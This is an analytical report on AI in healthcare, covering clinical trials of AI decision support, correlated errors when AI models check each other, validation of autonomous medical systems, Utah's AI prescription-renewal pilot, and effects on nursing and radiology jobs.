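*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 patients for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but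 failures were too rare to detect one reliably.

Experts who read the notes did see an improvement. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI, and the odds for treatment plans rose by a similar amount. Some patients probably benefited greatly. Michigan Public (2026) quotes an officer named Njeri as saying that without the tool she would have sent home a child whose condition a specialist later confirmed.

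Officers also ignored a lot of good advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 20% of the warnings fully and 57% partly, and the panel thought only 28% of their decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified. Following more of the advice might have helped patients, though the panel, too, was judging from documents.

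In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics examined each patient, wrote a care plan, read an AI system's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined the same patient separately and rated both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and university doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections also showed that the AI's advice didn't lead the health workers to detect significantly more cases.

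The health workers followed about a third of the AI's suggestions, but were barely better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. Missing information was only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the AI the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap.

Both studies used models that are now well behind the best. A newer model would probably give better advice, but the advice would still depend on what the health worker asked, noticed and wrote down.

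Checking with AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without it. The tool doesn't take over any of the officer's work, so it saves no staff time, whatever its effect on quality.

### Do AI checkers share the same blind spots?

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because models tend to make mistakes in the same places. An AI checking a person's work at least makes mistakes for different reasons than the person does.

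There is good evidence that language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people would probably match more than 33% of the time too. More worryingly, the most accurate models had the most similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

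Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked how much a panel of AI judges is worth. Each judge chose the better of two answers, and the researchers calculated the average correlation, *r*, between the judges' errors. A panel of *n* judges then carries as much information as this many independent ones:

Effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For ten judges built from small open models, *r* was 0.206, so the panel was equivalent to 10 ÷ 2.85 = 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from different companies, *r* was 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Those three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

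Suppose two such models each err on 8% of outputs, and the second checks the first. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of outputs, and the second model would catch 92% of the first model's errors. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on 4.9% of outputs, and the second model catches only 38% of the first model's errors.

Changing the type of AI that does the checking may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors.

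A checker that catches 38% of errors may still be worth having. In the test with 20 primary care doctors, no more than seven (35%) caught any one planted error. The tasks are too different for a proper comparison, but human review isn't a high standard to beat. The two models in the example would disagree on only about 6% of outputs, and half of those would contain a real error by the first model. A nurse could closely review the outputs where the models disagree, but treating the other 94% as verified would be dangerous because about one in 20 of them would be wrong.

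The overlap may be smaller in medicine, though the evidence is limited. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 medical cases on which each model scored worst, and describes the overlap between models as low. However, its average similarity score of 0.24 means that two models typically shared about 39 of their 100 worst cases, which seems like a lot if one model is meant to check the other.

A person and an AI make a better pair than two AI models. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which human errors differed more from AI errors than different AI models' errors did from each other. They want each hospital to measure the overlap before it adopts a tool, by recording the clinician's and the AI's answers separately and comparing both with the correct answer. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician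 alone is wrong in 8%, the AI alone in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases.

Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if the overlap exceeds a limit such as 1.2 times the rate expected if the errors were independent. The overlap in this example is 2.1 times that rate, but rejecting the tool seems too strict. The AI is right in 84% of the cases where the clinician is wrong, so it could still point out those errors. The rule is also hard to apply, since even an AI and a clinician with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases. A hospital would learn more from the number of shared errors, how serious they are, and how often the AI would object to a correct answer.

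An AI's check is also less independent when the clinician answers first. In 58 cases from a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, the AI listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. AI Consult reads the officer's notes before it comments, which may cause it to miss some errors. Penda could test this by having the model suggest a diagnosis from the symptoms before it sees the officer's.

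A second checker is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes if it has its own evidence. The laboratory's rules catch a contaminated potassium result because they also use the calcium result. In the pressure injury example, asking the family would add new evidence, but running a second model on the same chart would not.

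## Allowing AI to act without a check on each decision

An *autonomous system* is one whose decisions take effect without a clinician reviewing each one. Some of these systems diagnose or treat patients, and they are the best evidence against premise 2 of the argument, that someone must check each output before anyone acts on it. *Validation in advance*, which means testing the system on many cases before use, usually replaces the review of each decision.

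### A shock that nobody approves

Airports and railway stations keep automated external defibrillators on the wall for people whose hearts suddenly stop pumping. A bystander sticks two pads to the person's chest. The machine records the heart's electrical activity for a few seconds and looks for rhythms that a shock can correct, mainly ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of beating. If it finds one, it tells the bystander to press a button or, in some models, gives the shock by itself. The bystander's job is to make sure that nobody is touching the patient, not to check the diagnosis, since few bystanders can read a heart tracing.

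An automated defibrillator has to work without a cardiologist checking the heart tracing, because the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth with every minute of delay. Experts check its software beforehand instead. In 1997 an American Heart Association task force recommended that manufacturers test the software on at least 200 recordings of ventricular fibrillation and at least 100 of normal rhythms. The software should recognise more than 90% of the fibrillation recordings and advise no shock for more than 99% of the normal ones. Cardiologists can label these recordings without time pressure, and a manufacturer can use them to test every new version of the software.

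The instructions add a second safeguard by telling bystanders to attach the pads only to someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally. A healthy heart therefore gets a shock only if both the person and the machine make a mistake. In a trial at 993 North American sites, reported in 2004, 30 people survived a cardiac arrest where volunteers had defibrillators, compared with 15 where volunteers could give only CPR. Nobody received an inappropriate shock.

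Implanted defibrillators have a worse record, because they monitor the heart all day for years and have many more chances to be wrong. In one early trial, 11.5% of 719 patients received at least one shock they didn't need. The devices record each episode, so cardiologists could see that many were reacting too quickly, or to heart rates that weren't dangerous. A trial of 1,500 patients then tested settings that made the device wait longer or ignore slower rates. Either change cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by more than three-quarters, and ignoring slower rates also reduced deaths. These improvements depended on people examining shocks afterwards, without a cardiologist having to approve each one in advance.

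### Insulin doses every five minutes

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to live, but too much can make them unconscious. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin estimates blood sugar every five minutes, software predicts how it will change, and a pump gives more or less insulin. The system can make up to 288 dosing decisions a day. Checking each one for a minute would take a nurse almost five hours a day per patient.

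Brown and colleagues published a six-month randomised trial of such a system in 2019. The 112 people who used it increased their time in the target blood sugar range from 61% to 71% of the day, while 56 people with a sensor and an ordinary pump stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The software made more than five million decisions over the six months, far too many for anyone to review. The researchers could judge the results without checking each dose because the sensors recorded the patients' blood sugar.

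The same sensor lets the system correct some of its own errors. If a dose is slightly too large, blood sugar starts to fall, and the software can reduce the insulin before the patient is in danger. The pump also has dose limits and alarms, and the patient can take over. These systems replace a lot of the work done by patients and parents, especially at night, but most still rely on the patient to enter meals.

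The weak point is that the software relies on its sensor being accurate. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors were giving falsely low readings. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths that might be connected with the fault. A pump that relied on such a sensor would withhold insulin the patient needed. Testing the software in advance can't reveal a faulty batch of sensors made years later.

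### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices any loss of sight. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye doctor or recommends another screening in a year.

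Before authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A specialist reading centre with better photographs and scans supplied the ground truth. For the 819 people with complete results:

| | More than mild disease | No more than mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| AI referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| AI recommended screening again in a year | 25 | 556 |

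The AI missed 25 of the 198 people with disease, or nearly 13%. That would be unacceptable in a defibrillator, but retinal disease usually develops over years, so most missed patients have another chance to be diagnosed at the next screening. The software may well miss the same eye twice for the same reason, so the share of people with disease who are missed at both screenings could be higher than the fewer than 2% expected if misses were independent.

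An eye doctor sees everyone the AI refers, so a person checks its positive results. No one checks the negative results, and 4% of them (25 of 581) were wrong.

AI should also be compared with what patients would get without it, which is often no examination at all. In a 2024 trial by Wolf and colleagues of 164 young people with diabetes, every patient offered an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those given an ordinary referral saw an eye doctor within six months.

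### What 250 clean cases can prove

Before a hospital stops checking each of an AI system's decisions, it has to decide how many to review first. If doctors review 250 decisions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that errs occasionally will sometimes make 250 correct decisions in a row.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that one case is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 250 cases:

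- With an error rate of 2%, the chance of a clean run is 0.98²⁵⁰, or 0.6%.
- With an error rate of 1.2%, it is 4.9%.
- With an error rate of 0.5%, it is 29%.

Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small rates ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The limit is therefore about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

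| Cases reviewed, no errors found | Rules out error rates above | Errors that could remain per 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A single error changes the picture considerably. With one error in 250 cases, the limit rises from 1.2% to 1.9%.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error, which the planted-error tests suggest is unlikely. If they catch only half, the limit doubles, and 250 cases with no detected errors rule out only error rates above about 2.4%. A hospital should therefore measure its reviewers' detection rate before it decides to stop checking.

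Rare harms are the hardest to rule out by reviewing a sample of cases. If one decision in 2,000 would cause a fatal bleed, 250 reviewed cases would include no such decision 88% of the time, but a million decisions would include about 500. A sample is therefore less reassuring when the AI handles many drugs or conditions, because 250 cases with no errors may include hundreds of blood pressure tablets and only two blood thinners.

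### Monitoring after the test

The rule of three applies only to the system and the patients in the sample, and both can change. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes software at the University of Pennsylvania that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die soon and prompts their doctors to discuss the patients' wishes. During the covid-19 pandemic, it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths. Ravi Parikh, who led the study that found this, said the software had failed hundreds of times to prompt a discussion that might have spared a patient unnecessary chemotherapy. He added that many institutions don't routinely monitor their software. Even a change of laboratory supplier can make a model worse.

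Updates raise a similar problem. If the supplier replaces the model, the clean cases all came from the old one. Defibrillator manufacturers can rerun their library of recordings on the new version, but a chatbot that interviews patients might ask different questions after an update, and old transcripts don't contain patients' answers to them. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a device manufacturer's planned changes in advance, which in practice means agreeing on the tests an update has to pass.

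Monitoring takes skilled labour. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, said it took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months to audit two models for fairness and reliability. In the invented phone-call example, where a nurse reads each transcript for four minutes, the average of 57.5 hours per model is enough to read about 860 transcripts. A central team with 200 calls a day would handle that many calls in less than five days, but a clinic with five calls a day would need 172 days.

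If the central team repeated the audit every three months, it would spend 230 hours a year. Reading every transcript on 250 working days would take about 3,330 hours. Data scientists cost more per hour than nurses, and a language model that talks to patients may be harder to audit than Stanford's models, but the difference in hours is large enough to cover both. The cost of auditing a system hardly depends on how much work the system does, so auditing favours large organisations and common tasks. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, doubted that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in use.

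### When a check on the system is enough

The three machines show that premise 2 is too strong. A better version is that people must either check each output or keep measuring how often outputs of that kind lead to harm. The conclusion then becomes that AI can safely take over work whose outputs people can check easily, and also work whose outcomes they can measure well enough, even if checking a single output would take too much effort.

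A hospital can measure outcomes without knowing which outputs were right. To test software that predicts pressure injuries, it could randomly assign some wards to use the software and count the injuries on all wards, as CONCERN's trial did with deaths. But a hospital can't validate a system by checking whether its outputs look sensible, because the information needed to judge them may be at the bedside.

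The table adds prescription renewals, which Utah is testing, to the three machines.

| Decision | When the outcome shows | What limits the harm of one error |
|---|---|---|
| Shocking a heart | Within minutes, with a recording for later review | People use the machine only on someone who has collapsed |
| Adjusting insulin | Within hours, on the sensor | Dose limits, alarms and a new decision every five minutes |
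| Screening a retina | Days if a specialist re-examines the eye, otherwise perhaps years | Slow disease and annual screening |
| Renewing a prescription | Weeks or months, often at another clinic | Excluded drugs, the pharmacist and a cap on renewals |

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

For $4, patients in Utah can ask a chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription. State officials allowed this under a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that relaxes particular rules so a company can test a product. The 12-month agreement began in October 2025 and the first renewals followed in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

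A renewal works like this:

1. The patient confirms their identity and chooses a medicine from a list of about 190, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression.
2. The chatbot looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about the patient's health.
3. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

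The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances or injections. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that it can renew blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

The plan was to reduce human review in stages. According to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, doctors would review the first 250 cases before the prescription went out and the next 1,000 afterwards. Doctronic's co-founder told Fortune (2026) that the company would then check a random 10% of cases.

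The 250 cases originally covered the whole list, or little more than one case per drug. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state now requires 250 cases for each group of medicines, and officials must approve the move to the next stage. The state also removed butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Both changes improve the evidence, but they also suggest that the first version of the plan was too loose.

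#### The results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months, when doctors still reviewed everything. For every 1,000 cases, the published percentages amount to this:

- The AI recommended renewal in 720. The first doctor agreed in about 655 of them, and otherwise asked for more information.
- A second doctor looked at the remaining 65 and accepted about 43, leaving 22 that neither accepted.
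- The AI referred the other 280 to a clinician. Doctors considered about 87 of these referrals overly cautious.

Doctronic's headline figure of 97% agreement counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors accepted it. The second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. If two doctors had read every case, the second would probably have objected to some of the 655 renewals the first accepted. The first doctor's 91% agreement rate is the more natural measure, although the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, notes that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

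A bigger weakness is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a patient's failing kidneys, the reviewing doctor might miss the problem too. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports a similar objection from researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine. Some of the drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require regular blood tests, but public documents don't show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Without that access, the researchers argue, the system's rules can't use those records to decide when to escalate a case.

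Journalists obtained later figures that Doctronic reported to the state, covering January to September 2026. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. The rate was at least 2.2% if those 13 came from the completed requests, or 0.6% if they came from all 2,317. Because the review found these problems, the 1.2% limit for 250 clean cases doesn't apply. And if the AI completes only about a quarter of requests, it can't save much of a doctor's time, however accurate it is.

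Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since some referrals were overcautious. That may help patients, but the system would then approve cases like those it used to refer. The earlier reviews are little evidence of how it would handle them.

Checking 10% of cases can show that quality has collapsed, but it is a slow way to find rare errors, such as the AI mishandling one particular drug. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and one renewal in 500 is dangerous. The sample would include a dangerous renewal about once every five months, and by then about ten would have reached patients.

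So far, the pilot has mainly measured agreement with doctors rather than patient outcomes. Three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and it planned to measure most outcomes later. The absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a patient who bleeds because of a blood thinner may go to a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic.

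Refusing to renew a prescription can also cause harm, since a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets. And a busy doctor may approve an ordinary renewal without asking any questions. The best test would compare hospital admissions between patients who renew through the AI and similar patients who renew through their usual clinic. If the AI's patients were admitted no more often, the missing laboratory results would matter less than they seem to.

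#### Objections and current status

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot from the news. In spring 2026, 11 of its members asked the state to halt the pilot, warning about side effects and drug interactions. The state declined, as KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports, but later set up a joint working group with the board. The American Medical Association objected that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". Public Citizen, a consumer group, raised a similar objection in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), citing overdue blood tests and new medicines.

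Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, attributes such opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping the work, as Doctronic has in taking it, but neither interest is evidence about whether a patient on a blood thinner needs a blood test.

The original agreement expired in October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision by the state. On December 1, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the pilot as running. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that the state has also approved three new pilots that could end with AI providing care plans or medicines without human review. Two large health systems,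 Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

One of the newer pilots, from Nolla Health, treats mild acne with creams and gels. At first, two doctors must approve every prescription. The company can apply for lighter review only after the doctors have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed none of the conditions that should stop a prescription. A 5% disagreement rate seems reasonable for acne cream, though it would be alarming for blood thinners.

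### How much checking the law requires

Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. In January 2026 guidance, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. It had previously expected a list of options. Software for urgent decisions is generally still regulated as a device, because clinicians don't have time to review the basis for its advice.

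This test depends on whether a clinician could check the advice, so the software doesn't become a device if a nurse accepts every suggestion in two seconds. The rule therefore makes checking possible without making it likely, and the studies of automation bias suggest that people check much less often than they could.

Another federal rule makes independent review harder. Nonalgorithmic reports that from December 28, 2026, suppliers of certified record systems will no longer have to disclose how developers built a predictive tool or how well it performs. Doctronic considers its chatbot part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether it had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA said it hadn't authorised any AI chatbot.

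Much of the rule-making has therefore fallen to the states. RSM (2026), a consultancy, cites the American Medical Association's count of 250 health AI bills in 34 states this year. Some of the laws already in force differ a good deal in what they require people to check:

- **Insurers' decisions.** Since 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified clinician to make any decision to refuse or reduce care as medically unnecessary. A similar Arizona law on denials, signed in 2025, took effect in 2026. Software may still approve care by itself.
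- **Messages to patients.** In California, an AI-written message about a patient's health must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed it.
- **Nursing.** Since January 2026, Oregon has barred AI systems from using the title "nurse". This restricts what a company can call its product, but not which nursing tasks the product can do.

The insurance laws sensibly require a check where an error hurts the patient. But requiring a human decision achieves little if the human has no time to make one. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

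Utah's draft law of November 24, 2026, which legislators could take up in 2027, would define what counts as a real check. A licensed clinician would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with authority to change or reject it. The definition excludes checking a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that a form is complete, and letting the output go ahead unless someone objects. It also excludes review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information. Many of the reviews that hospitals now rely on might not qualify. Systems that act without a qualifying review could operate only in the sandbox.

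Some groups want to make autonomous AI easier to introduce. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft model bill from an association of state legislators, would recognise autonomous AI as a type of healthcare provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule that narrows what such a system may do. That would make it harder to respond to problems found through monitoring, even though monitoring is the justification for not checking each decision.

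The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The required oversight depends on the system's risk and autonomy, so the Act doesn't require a person to approve every output. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as emergency triage software, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices.

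### Who is liable when nobody checked

If a nurse signs an AI-written note without reading it and a patient is harmed, the nurse cannot use the AI as a defence. The nurse and the hospital can both face a claim, as they could over any other carelessly signed note. The manufacturer may also be liable if the product was defective. When an AI system acts without anyone's sign-off, it is less clear who should be held responsible.

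Utah's pilots put a licensed doctor's name on every AI renewal, including those the doctor never sees. The company must also have malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or set aside its own money. Under the state's guidance, patients keep all their usual legal remedies and companies may not broadly disclaim liability. But researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The state's slides list changes to the terms to clarify liability, which may resolve some of this conflict.

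Insurance pays for harm but doesn't prevent it. It could still encourage monitoring, because insurers have a reason to demand better evidence or a higher premium when claims rise. That works only if patients discover that an AI error harmed them and can afford to bring a claim.

The draft law would go further and treat whoever controls an autonomous system as a healthcare provider. A patient could recover the full amount from any one controller, possibly including a hospital that configured the system. When a clinician reviews a system's output, the draft would presume that the clinician met the standard of care unless they could reasonably have detected the error. The presumption wouldn't protect the hospital or the developer.

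Juries may push clinicians towards accepting what the AI tells them. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in the brain:

| What the mock jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| An AI had flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

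Radiologists who expect to lose in court if they overrule a correct flag from the software have a reason to defer to its wrong flags too, which would make their check less useful. Telling jurors about the software's false alarms removed the added legal risk of overruling it. A hospital that measures its software's positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, may therefore protect its staff as well as its patients.

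In a second study, about 75% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% against one who read it both before and after. Forming an opinion first may also help reviewers resist wrong advice, but it requires reading the scan twice, so it saves less time than a single reading after the AI's flag.

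## What has happened to nursing and medical jobs

If the effort of checking determines which work AI takes over, hospitals would probably cut desk jobs, where the work can be checked against the record, well before jobs that involve watching patients. Few cuts have become public so far. A layoff in New York fits this prediction fairly well, but one in Ohio doesn't.

### Twelve nurses in the Bronx

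In July 2026, Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off the 12 nurses in its utilization review department. The nurses read patients' charts, argued to insurers that the care was medically necessary, and contested refusals. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), said in *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) that the hospital was replacing them with AI-powered software from Datavant.

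When the nurses returned in February from a 41-day strike, the new software was already in place. According to Prism's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* (2026), they thought it was meant to clear the strike backlog, but the hospital told them to keep using it after caseloads returned to normal. The layoff letters are dated May 28.

Montefiore calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". A spokesperson told the Bronx Times (*Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, 2026) that the software was a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Datavant describes itself on its website as an AI platform.

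It is unclear who checks the work now. Ajita Mathew, a nurse at the hospital, said managers had told staff that "someone" would click on the necessary records in the chart, and those records would then go to the insurer. She couldn't tell whether "someone" meant a nurse or a machine. Marilyn Shuler, who lost her job after 39 years at Montefiore, asked the hospital to keep a licensed nurse on the final review.

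It's fairly easy to check that the software sent the pages an insurer asked for, since everything is in the record. It's harder to judge whether those pages make the best case for the patient. Suppose the insurer will pay for two more days only if the patient can't yet walk safely, and the software leaves out the physiotherapist's note about a near-fall. A reviewer would have to search the whole chart to notice the omission, and that search was much of the old job. Shuler says most of her cases were complex and didn't fit a template.

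Montefiore could also judge the software by comparing the share of claims that insurers refuse, and the share of those refusals overturned on appeal, with the figures from before the strike. A nurse wouldn't have to read every case, but payment figures don't show whether a patient went home too early while an appeal was pending.

The hospital cut desk work first, but the reason may have been that the job required no physical contact with patients, rather than that the work was easy to check. Software may not have taken over all of the work. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) reports that the nurses suspect managers are now doing some of it, which would mean that part of the work moved to people outside the union. As of December 8, no ruling on the nurses' complaints had been reported.

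### Heart monitors in Ohio

Mercy Health-Springfield, a large hospital in Ohio, is replacing dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms on screens and alert nurses to emergencies. Wilkins (2026) describes the replacement as AI in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*. The hospital says it is upgrading its monitoring technology to bring critical information closer to the bedside.

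Heart rhythm monitoring is part of watching for deterioration, the hardest to check of the eight clinical tasks scored earlier. A heart rhythm is easier to judge than a patient's overall condition, but when an alarm sounds, someone still has to find out whether the rhythm is abnormal or an electrode has come loose.

The hospital could therefore cut the technicians' jobs and still need people to do much of their work. Suppose a technician dismisses 60 false alarms per shift from the screen, at half a minute each. If nurses have to walk to the bedside instead, at two minutes per alarm, 30 minutes of a technician's time becomes two hours of nursing time. Software that suppressed most of the false alarms would avoid this, so the important measure is how many alarms reach the nurses.

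In telephone triage, medical coding and case management, there is more public evidence of AI products than of layoffs. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025) describes an AI caller from Hippocratic AI that helps patients prepare for appointments, at any hour and in many languages. This may help a patient who speaks Haitian Creole, but a product being on sale doesn't show that any hospital has cut posts. Hiring freezes are harder to detect than layoffs because a hospital can leave a retiring nurse's post unfilled without announcing a layoff.

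### Why growing employment can hide substitution

The number of nursing and medical jobs in the United States is still growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 3.4 million registered nurse jobs in 2024 and expects 5% more by 2034. It expects jobs for doctors to grow by 3% over the same period. In a 2025 survey by NSI Nursing Solutions, a recruitment company, hospitals reported that 9.6% of their registered nurse posts were vacant.

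Nursing employment can grow even while AI replaces some of nurses' work. Suppose a region has 100 nurses, an ageing population raises the need for nursing by 20%, and AI replaces a tenth of the nursing hours. The region then needs 120 × 0.9 = 108 nurses. Employment has grown by 8%, but without AI it would have grown by 20%. To measure AI's effect, researchers would have to compare nursing hours per patient, at a similar quality of care, in hospitals with and without the AI.

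Nursing could also stop growing without any layoffs. The bureau expects about 189,000 openings a year for registered nurses, but only about 17,000 of them come from growth. The rest come from nurses retiring or leaving. If hospitals used AI to leave one opening in ten unfilled, the number of nurses would level off.

A hospital that covers vacancies with AI may still be replacing hours that nurses would have worked, even though it dismisses nobody. In a statement to the US Senate, Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United disputed that there is a nationwide shortage. She said that nurses are unevenly distributed across the country, and that 1.2 million people with active nursing licences don't work as nurses. Better conditions might bring some of them back to fill those vacancies.

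### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or ten at most. In 2025 he clarified that he had meant only image analysis. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active US radiologists has since grown by about 10%. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (GRASP Lab, 2026) gives the official projection of 5% growth from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all jobs.

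Pay is better evidence of demand for radiologists than headcount. West (2025) points out in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* that the supply of radiologists is limited, so a fall in demand might lower their pay without changing their number. But their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, gives a lower average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. US prices rose by roughly 35% over that decade, so the real increase was nearer 10%, which is modest but doesn't suggest that the profession is dying.

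#### Checking, and the rules about who reads

A radiologist who checks an AI's reading has to look at the scan, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to sort true findings from false ones. Early mammogram software had a similar problem. By 2010, US clinicians used it on about 74% of mammograms, and Medicare paid extra for it. Mousa describes a study in which clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

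The much better software in Sweden's MASAI trial saved work mostly by replacing the second radiologist who would normally read each scan. American hospitals normally use only one radiologist per scan, so they could save as much work only by reporting some scans that no radiologist had looked at.

In the US, Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final read, and malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospital system, thinks these are the main obstacles to having AI read scans without a doctor. He says in Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now if regulation allowed it. AI would read the scans first, and radiologists would double-check only the abnormal ones. Sandra Scott,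 who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, called the idea a game-changer.

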